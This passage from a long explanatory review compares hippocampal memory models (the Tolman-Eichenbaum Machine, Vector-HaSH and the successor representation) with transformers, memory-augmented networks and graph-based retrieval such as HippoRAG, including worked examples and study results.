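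TEM also offers an explanation for why some cells in the mice rewarded on every fourth lap kept marking the same lap on a track of a different shape. In TEM, structural units learn that the full cycle is four laps long, and hippocampal units get their preferred lap from them. The model therefore predicts lap-specific cells in the entorhinal cortex, where the original experimenters had not recorded.

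### From TEM to a transformer

The sum that retrieves the bakery looks a lot like attention, the key-value lookup inside a transformer. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, worked out how close the two are. Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer needs position encodings, lists of numbers that usually mark a token as the tenth or eleventh in the sequence. To turn a transformer into a version of TEM, they made three changes:

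- Queries and keys come only from the position encodings, and values come only from what the network observes. An ordinary transformer mixes the two.
- The query is the present position, and the keys and values cover only earlier steps, since a walker has no memory of places it has yet to visit.
- The network computes each position encoding from the previous one, using a learned matrix for the action taken. The encoding then marks a place in the layout and not a place in the sequence.

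With *G* and *X* standing for all the stored structural and sensory codes, the two retrieval rules are

$$\text{TEM: } \hat x=\alpha\,gG^{\top}X \qquad\qquad \text{transformer: } \hat x=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{gG^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)X$$

where α is a constant and *d* is the length of the keys. The derivation takes a single step of TEM's retrieval, leaves out its nonlinear function, and assumes that training would make two extra weightings constant. Those are reasonable simplifications, but they mean that the match is close and not exact.

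The transformer version learned from far fewer examples. Its training stopped after 20,000 updates, while the original TEM could need up to 50,000. Whittington and colleagues say this is not a fair comparison, because no one had optimised the original code for speed. Grid-like and band-like patterns appeared in the position encodings, but the researchers base their argument on the mathematics, not on these patterns.

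Ordinary language models lack the third change, which is the part of the modified transformer that acts as a hippocampal map. A common scheme, rotary position encoding, rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends only on the token's position in the text. Whittington, Warren and Behrens speculate that in language, grammar might play the role that space plays in navigation. They also note that people with severe hippocampal damage can talk and understand speech, which suggests that any such process for language runs in the cortex.

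Some of this machinery may not need stored memories. In *A tale of two algorithms*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025) argue that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, keeps short lists in ongoing neural activity. The contents sit in "slots", and a learned structure controls them without changing the connections between cells.

### Faster successors

TEM is hard to use at the scale of a language model because it must multiply its matrices one after another, so a computer cannot process a whole sequence at once. Someone also has to specify the actions in advance. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) addresses both problems with a transformer that receives an unlabelled mix of actions and objects. It learns to turn each token into an angle of rotation, ideally zero for an object. The current position is the sum of all the angles so far, and computers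 can calculate such running sums in parallel.

A sum gives the same answer in any order. This works for a grid, where going north then east leads to the same place as going east then north, but not for a family tree, where a father's brother and a brother's father are different people. MapFormers can handle layouts where order matters, but only by going back to calculating one step at a time.

On artificial tests that involved navigating, ignoring distractors and matching nested brackets, the networks generalised almost perfectly to cases unlike their training data, while standard transformers failed. Rambaud and colleagues also report better next-token prediction on naturalistic data. This is encouraging, but a model can predict words better for many reasons, so the improvement does not show that it has built a map of what the text describes.

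*Hippoformer* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents mm-TEM, a version of TEM that keeps structural and sensory codes separate but replaces TEM's matrix of memories with a small neural network that continues to adjust its weights while in use. The Hippoformer model runs mm-TEM alongside a transformer that sees only a short stretch of recent input. The transformer stores recent steps exactly, and mm-TEM keeps a less precise record of the longer past, organised by position.

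They tested these systems on flat grids and on a simulated three-dimensional environment, where the task was to predict what a moving viewer would see. Papernotes' *Hippoformer* (2026), a third-party summary of the paper, gives the prediction errors for the three-dimensional task, in thousandths:

| Model | One step ahead | Many steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.29 | 36.13 |
| Titans | 1.32 | 33.42 |
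| mm-TEM alone | 5.10 | 14.30 |
| Hippoformer | 1.27 | 9.71 |

Titans compresses past input into the weights of a small network, and mm-TEM uses the same type of memory. Comparing the two therefore comes closest here to testing the structural code by itself. Over many steps, mm-TEM's error was less than half that of Titans. One step ahead, its error was about four times as large, because a map is less useful for predicting the next step than an exact copy of what has just happened.

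On the grids, the accuracy of the transformer and Titans collapsed on sequences longer than the 128 steps they had trained on, whereas mm-TEM still predicted about 40% of observations correctly after 4,096 steps. mm-TEM generalised much worse without the parts of its training that forced the memory to tie structure to content, which also suggests that the separation helps it generalise.

All of this is very different from working with text. The viewer's moves are known and have the same effect everywhere, the worlds are synthetic, and Hippoformer has a single transformer layer. Nobody has shown that it would help a language model remember documents.

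### Do the grids mean anything?

Grid-like units have appeared in many trained networks, and some researchers have treated them as evidence about what the brain is doing. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that networks trained on path integration develop triangular lattices if their units cannot have negative firing rates. The trained networks also matched neural recordings better than hand-designed models did.

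Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), doubted that path integration was responsible for the grid-like units seen in trained networks. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres across. Most could locate themselves to within 10 cm, but few developed any grid-like units.

Whether grids appeared depended on the form in which the network was trained to output its position. Ordinary coordinates and simple bumps of activity centred on each place produced no grids. Grids appeared reliably only when the output was a bump with a ring of inhibition around it, in one particular mathematical form, and real place cells have no such ring. The programmer's choice of bump width also set the spacing of the grid. Each network produced a single spacing, while the brain has several, each roughly 1.4 times the last.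 Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would probably never have predicted grid cells if no one had already discovered them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids appear in the cases their theory predicts and not in others. Both groups accept that the target matters, but they disagree about how well the theory predicts the outcome. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks outside the theory's predicted range formed no lattices, but that most networks inside it formed none either. Later models have produced grids with several spacings by combining path integration with a requirement that the code be efficient.

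TEM predicts objects and never has to report a position, so the choice of bump does not arise. But if thousands of networks can navigate without grids, then grids in a network are still weak evidence that the brain is solving the same problem. Networks learn to path-integrate much more reliably than they develop grids. *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (2026) reports that a network trained only to predict the next item from the actions taken learns both to path-integrate and to bind items to positions.

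Grids matter even less to an engineer. Some versions of mm-TEM were accurate despite poor lattices, although better lattices tended to go with better long-range prediction. Other designers avoid the dispute by building in a fixed grid from the start, as in Vector-HaSH.

### How mice learn a layout

All these comparisons look at networks after training, but Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, followed the course of learning. They recorded thousands of CA1 cells while mice learned to collect rewards on two virtual tracks that differed only slightly. At first the cells responded similarly to similar-looking stretches. As the mice improved, the responses became less alike, until each stage of the task had a distinct code. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*,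 describes these codes as reflecting the structure of the task as well as the animal's position.

Sun and colleagues then trained several kinds of sequence model on the same problem. Standard artificial neural networks did not naturally learn the way the mice did. The model that matched both the final codes and how they developed was the clone-structured causal graph, which has hidden copies of each observation. Raju, George and colleagues used this type of model to argue that space is a learned sequence.

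This counts against any simple claim that the hippocampus learns as a transformer does. It weakens the idea that TEM describes how an animal first works out a layout more than it weakens TEM's main claim, which is about reusing a layout in a new place. However, the winning model cannot process a sequence in parallel, and its training method is incompatible with the usual way of training language models.

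### Maps inside language models

An ordinary language model might not need any of these additions if it can already infer a layout from a description. In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues tested this by labelling the squares of a grid with words whose ordinary meanings had nothing to do with the layout, then giving Meta's Llama 3.1 a long random walk over them. As the walk grew longer, the model's internal representations of the words rearranged themselves to match the grid. So a standard transformer can pick up a layout from its context window alone. Wang and colleagues found that language models can also plan routes on a memorised map.

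An earlier study showed that a model can give good directions without an accurate map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The turns it predicted were almost always legal, but the street map implied by its answers was badly wrong, and its routes broke down when the researchers forced it to take detours. That network was far smaller than today's language models and was trained only on routes, so the result is weak evidence about their limits. But it shows why a test should include blocked roads, as Tolman's did.

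The *Bio-Inspired Spatial Reasoning Transformer*, one attempt to add hippocampal parts for this purpose, gained 8.1% on SpaRTUN, a set of spatial reasoning problems in text. It combines grid-cell encodings, a place-cell memory and a form of attention modelled on how a Hopfield network settles. On complex relations, the attention module accounted for 63.6% of the improvement, so most of that gain came from a better associative memory, not from the grid-cell encodings.

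### When a reusable layout helps

A learned layout helps when many situations share it and the system knows what each step does. A company's records can come close to meeting these conditions. Every employee has an office, and every office has closing dates, so a program that has learned this pattern can go from Priya to her office in Lisbon to its closing dates in August, and can do the same for a new colleague. The program can use the layout to work out where to look for a closing date, but it can't find one that nobody has recorded.

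The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learns from sequences of labelled moves, which an archive of notes doesn't provide. A sentence such as "Priya moved to the Lisbon office in March" would first have to be converted into a move of a known type, and ordinary prose has no fixed list of types. The notes are also in no particular order. *Building spatial world models* (2025) addresses the ordering problem with a network designed to assemble a map from separate, disconnected memories, but its maps are still spatial.

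A diary or a collection of news reports has little repeated structure to learn. Most of its useful links are one-off facts, such as two actors having appeared in the same film, and knowing how other archives are laid out would not help anyone infer them. For such material, it makes more sense to record each link as it turns up.

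## A fixed grid of addresses for memories: the Vector-HaSH model

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine is little help for storing a diary, because the events in a diary follow no common layout. The brain's spatial cells could still help if their firing patterns served as ready-made addresses to which the brain could attach any memory. *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network built on this idea, called Vector-HaSH.

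Chandra and colleagues start from the old puzzle of why one circuit handles both places and events. It may have evolved for places and taken on events later, or it may have evolved for events and use place only as a handy index. They argue for a third answer, that the grid's regular structure is equally useful for both, even when a memory has nothing to do with space. If they are right, it would be the best reason yet to give a map to a program that stores notes. Their evidence comes from simulations and mathematical proofs, with no new recordings from animals or people.

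### Many addresses from few cells

Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in a module share the same spacing. In the model, a module whose pattern repeats every λ steps has λ² cells, each representing a group of real cells, and exactly one is active at a time.

A corridor is simpler than a floor because a module there needs only λ cells. Suppose one module repeats every 3 steps and another every 4. At step 7, the first is one step into its cycle and the second is three steps into its cycle. Each step from 0 to 11 gives a different pair of cycle positions, so seven cells label twelve positions in the corridor.

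On a floor, the same two modules have 9 + 16 = 25 cells and label 144 positions. Another module with a period of 5 brings this to 50 cells and 3,600 positions. Each new module adds to the number of cells but multiplies the number of addresses:

$$\text{grid cells}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i^2,\qquad \text{addresses}=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i^2$$

Chandra and colleagues give the example of ten modules with 100 states each, which have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, addresses and use 1,000 grid cells. The number of hippocampal cells needed to keep every address stable grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so the whole circuit still has on the order of a thousand cells. The example is idealised. A walk can reach every combination of states only if no two modules' periods share a common factor, so ten modules could not all have exactly 100 states. Most of the simulations used three or four modules.

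### One memory, stored and recalled

Three sets of connections do the work:

- The connections from grid cells to hippocampal cells are random and never change.
- The connections from hippocampal cells back to grid cells form once, before the circuit stores anything, and then stay fixed.
- The connections between hippocampal cells and the cells that carry sights, sounds and other content change with every new memory.

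The grid cells and hippocampal cells together form a scaffold, a fixed set of stable internal states that can hold arbitrary content. Suppose the circuit stores the meeting with the colleague in the station café:

1. The grid modules settle on an address that no other memory uses.
2. The random connections turn this address *g* into a pattern of hippocampal activity, $h=[W_{hg}\,g-\theta]_+$. Each hippocampal cell adds up its inputs and fires only if the total exceeds a threshold θ.
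3. The circuit adjusts the connections, in both directions, between this pattern and the activity that stands for the café, the face and the voice.

A week later, the smell of the café supplies part of that activity:

4. The cue drives the hippocampal cells through the connections from step 3 and produces a rough version of *h*.
5. The rough pattern drives the grid cells, and in each module only the cell with the largest input stays active. If three competing cells receive 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the outcome is the same as if they had received 0, 1 and 0. The original address therefore comes back without error.
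6. The address regenerates the exact hippocampal pattern through the random connections.
7. That pattern reconstructs the rest of the memory, including the colleague's face, in a single pass.

In the simulations, this loop reliably corrected noise several times as large as the hippocampal pattern itself.

Vector-HaSH completes patterns among the addresses rather than the memories. Its stable states are evenly spaced before any memory is stored, whereas in a Hopfield network the stored memories determine which states are stable, so similar memories interfere with one another. Chandra and colleagues compare Vector-HaSH's stable states to a clothesline, on which people can hang any clothes. The design is a working version of the indexing theory, with a pointer in the hippocampus and the content in the cortex.

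### Fading instead of collapse

The network stores the details of memories in its changeable connections, and the number of these connections limits how much information it can hold in total, so 10²⁰ addresses don't guarantee room for 10²⁰ detailed memories. The important property is how a network behaves near its storage limit.

Once a Hopfield network is full, storing one more pattern can destroy all the others. Sharma, Chandra and Fiete (2022) call this the memory cliff in *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold*, and designed a network named MESH to avoid it. MESH, the forerunner of Vector-HaSH, has a similar scaffold but no grid cells. Its addresses are arbitrary labels in which a set number of units are on. With 32 units and 3 of them on, 4,960 labels are possible. As Sharma and colleagues stored more patterns in one MESH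 network, each pattern came back in less detail, but the total information the network returned stayed close to the theoretical maximum.

Vector-HaSH likewise recalls every pattern perfectly until the number of patterns equals the number of hippocampal cells. Beyond that, the information recovered per pattern falls in inverse proportion to the number stored. By this rule, a network with 400 hippocampal cells returns roughly half of each pattern's information after 800 memories and about a ninth after 3,600, when a network with periods 3, 4 and 5 runs out of addresses. Even then, the blurred result is closer to the right memory than to any other.

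The loss is gradual because step 7 runs only once. Interference among the stored memories blurs the output, but that output never goes back into the loop as a new cue. A Hopfield network feeds its output back as the next cue, so its errors compound.

These figures depend partly on how the simulations set the changeable connections. To save time, Chandra and colleagues mostly computed the best possible values directly, and cite a learning rule that neurons could plausibly follow to get the same result. With the simplest rule, which strengthens links between cells that fire together, detail also fades gradually, but starts to fade well before the number of memories reaches the number of hippocampal cells.

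They also compared Vector-HaSH with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The autoencoder had the same dimensions, but all of its weights were trainable. On small greyscale photographs, Vector-HaSH reproduced the stored images much better, and the autoencoder's performance dropped sharply. This suggests that fixing a small part of a memory network in advance can help. The scaffold holds only about 40,000 of roughly 2.9 million weights, and the network learns the rest. The experiment didn't compare Vector-HaSH with a transformer or with a file on a disk.

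### Sequences as steps on the grid

Events have an order, so a memory for events also has to produce what came next. An asymmetric Hopfield network does this with connections that lead from each stored pattern to the following one. Chandra and colleagues tried four designs, which differ in what each state has to bring back:

| What each state must recall | Steps recalled |
|---|---|
| The whole next pattern (asymmetric Hopfield network) | about 50 |
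| The whole next pattern, with grid cells correcting errors | about 100 |
| The whole next grid address | about 30 |
| The shift from this address to the next | 14,000 |

Only the last design recalled its whole sequence. Animals' grid cells already respond to movement, so the network needs only a direction and a distance to reach the next address. A network with periods 5, 9 and 13 has 342,225 addresses, and specifying one takes about 18 bits. Specifying one of six directions takes fewer than 3 bits, while a photograph takes thousands. When Chandra and colleagues tested this explanation by allowing a wider range of shifts, the number of steps recalled fell about as fast as expected from the extra information needed to specify each shift.

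The figure of 14,000 is the number of addresses, and the memories attached to them fade as usual. The network recalls a long sequence of images blurred but in the right order, because it never uses a blurred image to find the next address. A small conventional neural network with 250 hidden units produces the shifts from one address to the next. It is less like what is known of the hippocampus than the rest of the model is. Chandra and colleagues describe a variant without this small network, in which the recalled content triggers the next shift.

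MESH shows that a store of separate items needs only fixed, well-spaced labels, which can be arbitrary. A regular grid allows shifts from one address to the next, which arbitrary labels don't because they have no "next one to the left". The grid also makes the scaffold easier to set up. A grid scaffold with 3,600 addresses can in theory become stable at all of them after learning at about 75 neighbouring ones, whereas a scaffold with random labels has to visit nearly all of them. Chandra and colleagues infer that a young animal could prepare its scaffold for life by exploring one small area.

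### Eleven simulated rooms

Chandra and colleagues also simulated the experiment in which rats visited eleven rooms. The network had 99 grid cells, 342 hippocampal cells and 176,400 addresses. Each room received a randomly placed patch of 100 addresses, one for each location, and each location had its own landmark.

After learning all eleven rooms without rehearsal in between, the network could still locate itself in any of them from a landmark. In the dark, given one landmark, it could also track its position from its movements alone and predict the other landmarks along the way. Those predictions grew fainter as it learned more rooms, as one would expect with 1,100 landmarks and only 342 hippocampal cells. The hippocampal patterns for different rooms were as unrelated to each other as those in the rats.

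This agreement with the rat data is weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven patches placed at random among 176,400 addresses will rarely overlap, so unrelated patterns follow almost directly from the assumption that each room gets a random starting address. Chandra and colleagues leave how the brain would choose that address to later work. The model also reproduces the cells that fire differently before left and right turns, but only because the programmers reset the address by hand when the context changes. About 96% of its hippocampal cells then distinguish the two kinds of trial, which is close to the share Wood and colleagues found in rats but far above the share Lipton and Eichenbaum found.

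Like real place cells, the simulated ones in Vector-HaSH keep their firing locations when the grid fails, because sensory input can drive them directly. TEM has more trouble accounting for this.

### Memory palaces

People who compete at memorising use a technique called the method of loci, or the memory palace. They imagine walking through a building they know well and placing an image of each item at a landmark along the way. To recall the items, they imagine walking the same route again. It seems odd that this helps, since they must remember the landmarks as well as the items.

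Chandra and colleagues' explanation of the memory palace depends on recall being consistent, even if it is blurred. A remembered childhood home may be a poor copy of the real one, but the network returns the same copy whatever the cue, so the copy can serve as an address. The recalled landmarks act as a second scaffold, and new items attach to them through connections that are still mostly unused. In the simulations, the network recalled new items almost perfectly even when the landmarks were badly blurred. The account also predicts that a familiar sequence with no spatial content should work as a memory palace if it is rich enough in detail.

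How well the method of loci works in people is less certain than its fame suggests. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues scanned 23 leading memory athletes and found nothing special in their brain anatomy, though the connections between regions differed from other people's, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *How to super-size your memory* (2017). They then divided 51 untrained people into three groups. One practised the method of loci for half an hour a day over six weeks, another trained working memory (holding several things in mind at once), and the third had no training. The researchers tested everyone's recall of a list of 72 words after 20 minutes and after 24 hours, then tested them on a new list four months later, according to Stanford Medicine's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections* (2017).

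Before training, the loci group recalled 27 words on average. Their memory improved, and the people whose brain connectivity came to resemble the athletes' improved more, with gains lasting up to four months. The experiment shows that ordinary people can learn the technique, but not that it works because it uses places, since no group learned a mnemonic without them.

Ondřej (2025) pooled the experiments that compared the method of loci with simple repetition for recalling a list in order straight away (*The method of loci in the context of psychological research*). Across 3,006 adults, the method had a large advantage of *d* = 0.88, meaning that average scores differed by 0.88 of a standard deviation. For young adults alone, the advantage was 0.42, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.80. The larger figure includes studies that tested the same older adults before and after training, so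 practice alone might have raised their scores. Ondřej also found strong signs that unsuccessful studies went unpublished, judged 89% of the experiments on young adults to be at high risk of bias, and rated the evidence for that group as very low in quality. The method probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The evidence on why the method of loci helps is also thin, and it supports the role of the scaffold more than that of space. One experiment in Ondřej's review found that people didn't need to imagine moving through the building. Another found that the time they took to get between landmarks didn't depend on the distance. Two studies found the method no better than the pegword technique, in which people learn a fixed list of cue words and then picture each new item with its cue, although a third found the method of loci superior. A fixed, familiar and ordered set of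 cues may be all that people need, as the prediction about non-spatial palaces implies.

There are other explanations of why the method works. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* tested memory athletes who can memorise 300 random words in 15 minutes, and proposes that the method combines two memory systems, one for maps and one for habits. Ondřej suggests that vivid images and personal associations lead people to process the items more deeply, which would help with or without a scaffold. Engineers have borrowed the metaphor anyway, in software such as MemPalace, but its test results are not evidence about how the method works in people.

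### Doubts about the circuit

In a 2025 interview with MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Ila Fiete, the senior researcher on Vector-HaSH, called it a "first-draft model." Several parts of it are open to question.

The hexagonal pattern seems to matter least. In *Are Grid Cells Hexagonal for Performance or by Convenience?*, Mir, Yao and colleagues (2024) stored images of digits, clothes and everyday objects in versions of Vector-HaSH with square and hexagonal grids. Recall was practically the same at every noise level and network size they tried. They conclude that brains may use hexagonal grids because these are easy to grow. They tested images stored at points along a path, but not long sequences recalled by shifts, where the grid's geometry would be more likely to matter.

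The random connections may not need to be random either. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *Bridging Silicon and the Hippocampus*, prove that a simple digital circuit that scrambles bits by a fixed rule keeps patterns about as distinct as random connections do, and gives exactly the same result every time. This is convenient for chip designers, but the idea is much more speculative as a claim about the brain, and Chuma and colleagues admit that they can't identify what in the brain would correspond to their choice of rule.

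A more serious problem is that Vector-HaSH has no dentate gyrus and no links among hippocampal cells, both of which the leading theory of pattern separation and completion depends on. Chuma and colleagues ask why evolution would keep the long route through the dentate gyrus if a loop between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus were enough. They suggest that the direct loop supplies stable addresses and the long route creates distinct codes for new relations. In a 2025 review, Rolls still argues that CA3 stores episodes and that a large set of return connections lets the cortex recall as many memories as CA3 can hold. His theory has the advantage of support from studies of animals with damage to particular subregions.

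Sun and colleagues' mice raise another difficulty for the model, because their hippocampal codes for two similar tracks grew apart only gradually. If the brain simply gave each track its own address, one would expect the codes to differ as soon as the mouse could tell the tracks apart. Gradual separation looks more like learning the structure of a task. Chickadee barcodes do fit the model's predictions, because each hiding event gets its own pattern.

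The anatomical evidence is also inconclusive. The upper layers of the entorhinal cortex send signals to the hippocampus and the deeper layers receive signals back, but the model needs a loop that returns to the same grid cells. Recent work has found that the deeper layers send a copy of their output back to the hippocampus, which makes such a loop a little more plausible. The layer that contains most grid cells also matures before the hippocampus does, which fits the model.

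Chandra and colleagues name three findings that would undermine central parts of the model: connections from grid cells to the hippocampus that change faster than the return connections, damage to grid cells that leaves memory for events intact, and grid activity that differs between imagining a childhood home and using the same home as a memory palace. The prediction about damage is the most important. Place cells can persist without a stable grid, but this doesn't show whether memory for events would survive grid cell damage, because an animal might keep its place cells and still lose that memory.

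### What exact addresses would add to a computer

Most of what Vector-HaSH achieves is hard for neurons but easy for a computer. A 67-bit label has more than 10²⁰ possible values, and ordinary error-correcting codes protect it from noise. A program that stores each note separately has no memory cliff, because a new note doesn't disturb the old ones. The notes don't fade either, so gradual loss of detail would make an archive of text worse. A date on each note preserves the order of events.

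The model could be more useful where a system can't store everything. Titans and mm-TEM compress a long past into the weights of a small network, so they risk interference between old and new information, and a fixed scaffold might make their forgetting more predictable. Fiete's group plans to study how such memories could fit into modern machine learning, but so far it has tested Vector-HaSH only on random patterns and images, not on text or inside a language model. Low-power hardware is another possible use. *A bio-inspired hardware implementation of an analog spike-based hippocampus memory model* (2026) describes a circuit for devices that must process sensor data on the spot with little energy.

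Hippocampal firing rates in Vector-HaSH also indicate whether an input is new. Stored inputs produce rates within a narrow range and new ones fall outside it, so a simple detector can separate the two without adjustment as memories accumulate. Plain retrieval has no such signal and returns its top few notes even when none is relevant. But the signal may not work as well for user questions, because the familiar cues in these simulations were versions of stored patterns, and a question is usually not a damaged copy of the note that answers it.

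The addresses would not help the office assistant. Vector-HaSH gives each memory either an arbitrary address or the one next to the previous memory's, so nearby addresses reflect closeness in time at most. The notes about Priya's move to Lisbon and the Lisbon office's closure in August would be near each other only if someone happened to file them one after the other.

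## Retrieving documents by walking a graph: HippoRAG and the successor representation

The note about Priya's move and the note about the August closure share the phrase "Lisbon office", and a program could record that link. HippoRAG (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a whole archive. It turns the text into a graph of linked phrases, then searches by starting a random walk from the phrases in the question. Its design is based on the indexing theory of the hippocampus.

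A separate line of research treats place cell activity as a prediction of where an animal will go next. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) showed that these predictions and HippoRAG's random walk depend on the same matrix. If the hippocampus computes that matrix, HippoRAG and the hippocampus perform similar computations.

### Counting future visits

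Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993 in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. It is a table *M* with a row and a column for every state, such as a place in a room. The entry in row *s* and column *s′* is the expected number of visits to *s′* by an agent starting at *s*, with later visits counting for less.

A corridor has three places in a line, A, B and C. From A or C a walker can only step to B, and from B the walker goes left or right with equal probability. A discount of 0.5 halves the weight of a visit for each step into the future. If the walker starts at A, that counts as a visit to A with weight 1. The next step leads to B, which adds 1/2 to B's total. The step after that leads to A or C with equal probability, which adds 1/8 to each. Over an endless walk, the totals are 7/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C.

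| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

If *T* holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and γ is the discount, the general formula is

$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

The table keeps the agent's movements separate from the rewards it finds. The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and multiplying *M* by the list of rewards gives the value of every state. If there is food only at C, the values of A, B and C are the entries in the last column, 1/6, 1/3 and 7/6. If the food moves to A, the first column gives the new values without further exploration. An agent that had learned only the values would have to relearn them by trial and error, and one that had stored only *T* would have to search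 through possible futures.

An agent can also build *M* without ever working out *T*. After each step from one state to the next, it corrects the row for the state it has just left:

$$M(s_t,s')\leftarrow M(s_t,s')+\eta\left[\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')+\gamma M(s_{t+1},s')-M(s_t,s')\right]$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the term 𝟙 is 1 if *s′* is the state just left and 0 otherwise. The method's weakness is that *M* depends on how the agent usually moves, so a new wall or a change of habit makes *M* wrong until enough new steps have corrected it.

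### Place cells as columns of the table

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that the hippocampus stores this table. On their account, each cell stands for one possible future place *s′* and fires at the animal's present place *s* in proportion to *M(s, s′)*. A place field is then a column of the table, and the activity of all the cells at one moment is a row. In the corridor, the cell for C would fire strongly at C, weakly at B and very weakly at A.

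In an open room, the successor representation gives the same round firing fields as the older view, because an animal wandering at random soon returns to nearby spots. The two views differ where something constrains the animal's movement. On a track that rats always run in one direction, the places ahead become predictable early, so a cell should start firing before the rat arrives and its field should stretch backwards, as experimenters have found. A wall should split a field, because the far side may be close in distance but many steps away. Recordings also show that place fields change near a new barrier and stay much the same farther off.

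The theory also covers non-spatial tasks. In one brain-imaging study, people watched a sequence of abstract pictures that followed a random walk on a hidden graph with clusters. Activity patterns in the hippocampus were more alike for pictures in the same cluster, as expected if pictures with similar successors get similar codes. Stachenfeld and colleagues also suggest that grid cells hold a compressed version of the table, which would help remove noise from the predictions.

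The theory only partly explains an experiment in which rats swam in a ring-shaped pool with a hidden platform. The rats had the most place fields in the segment with the platform and the second most in the segment before it, which the theory explains by where they swam and lingered. But the theory also predicts larger fields near the platform, and the fields there were about the same size as elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues call their model an incomplete account of how rewards affect place fields. Most of the evidence for the theory also came from other groups' already published experiments, and explaining existing results is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

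### Tests and rivals since 2017

Brain imaging in people has given mixed results. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) repeatedly showed people a sequence of four items and found successor-like activity in both the early visual cortex and the hippocampus. The design can't rule out that people worked out the next items step by step instead of looking them up in a stored table. In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, simulations of a standard successor representation produced patterns qualitatively different from those in the hippocampus. People in that task travelled between all start and end points equally often in both directions, so the successor representation could not distinguish routes that converged from routes that diverged, though the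 hippocampus did. However, the layout was small and fixed, and a detailed table of transitions may be of little use there.

Dileep George published a critique of the successor representation in 2024, which Millidge cites as evidence that the brain claim is in dispute. George's earlier work with Rikhye and colleagues, *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021), offers a rival account. It addresses how an animal knows what state it is in, which the table *M* leaves out. *M* needs a list of distinct states, and if those states were just what a rat sees, identical corners would share a row. The clone-structured graph avoids this with its hidden copies of each observation, and George and colleagues found that it could also link separate episodes and transfer a learned layout. An animal with such a graph could work out its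 predictions when it needed them, without storing *M*.

Raju, George and colleagues add that plotting each cell's activity on a floor plan may itself create some of the puzzling findings that theories of place cells try to explain. Mouse recordings by Sun and colleagues also favour Raju and colleagues' model.

The most recent test favours the table but places it in the subiculum, which receives CA1's output. Many cells there fire along walls, and the standard explanation is that each cell has a preferred distance and direction to a boundary. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) instead fed simulated place cells into a successor model and trained it on the paths that real rodents had taken. Rodents stay close to walls. In one recording, the animal spent 85.7% of its time in the outer half of the box's area.

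In the recordings, 528 of 1,285 subicular cells (41.1%) met the criterion for a boundary cell, against 427 of 1,200 units (35.6%) in the successor model. Far fewer cells met it in a control population of ordinary place cells. The real cells also preferred short distances and directions at right angles to the walls, as the successor model predicts. The usual version of the older theory assumes that its cells are spread evenly over all directions, and a version without that assumption might do better. Bennett and colleagues also found that the subiculum predicted further ahead than CA1.

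This supports the idea of a predictive map, though not quite the 2017 version. In this model, place cells are the input, and the long-range predictions appear one stage later. It is still an open question whether place cells themselves are columns of *M*.

### PageRank uses the same table

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, ranks web pages by how often a walker following links at random forever would land on each one. In personalized PageRank, the walker follows a link with probability γ at each step and otherwise jumps back to one of a few chosen starting pages. Pages near the starting pages therefore score higher than equally popular pages far away.

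If *p* gives the probability of restarting at each node, and π is the list of final scores, the scores have to satisfy

$$\pi=\gamma T^{\top}\pi+(1-\gamma)p$$

The first term is what reaches each node along links, and the second is what arrives through restarts. Moving the π terms to one side and inverting gives

$$\pi=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma T^{\top})^{-1}p=(1-\gamma)M^{\top}p$$

So the PageRank scores are the successor table multiplied by a constant and by the starting points. For a walk that always restarts at A in the corridor, the scores are half of row A, or 7/12, 1/3 and 1/12. The walk gives C a score even though C has no direct link to A, which plain retrieval can't do.

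Millidge extends the comparison, saying that the question in a search plays the role that reward plays in navigation. This holds only if the table is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. PageRank from A uses row A, which counts how often a walker from A visits each place. The value of each place when the reward is at A uses column A, which counts how often a walker from each place visits A. After the same scaling, the values are 7/12, 1/6 and 1/12, so B has half the score it had under PageRank. B scores lower because every walk from A goes to B first, but only half of the walks from B go to A first.

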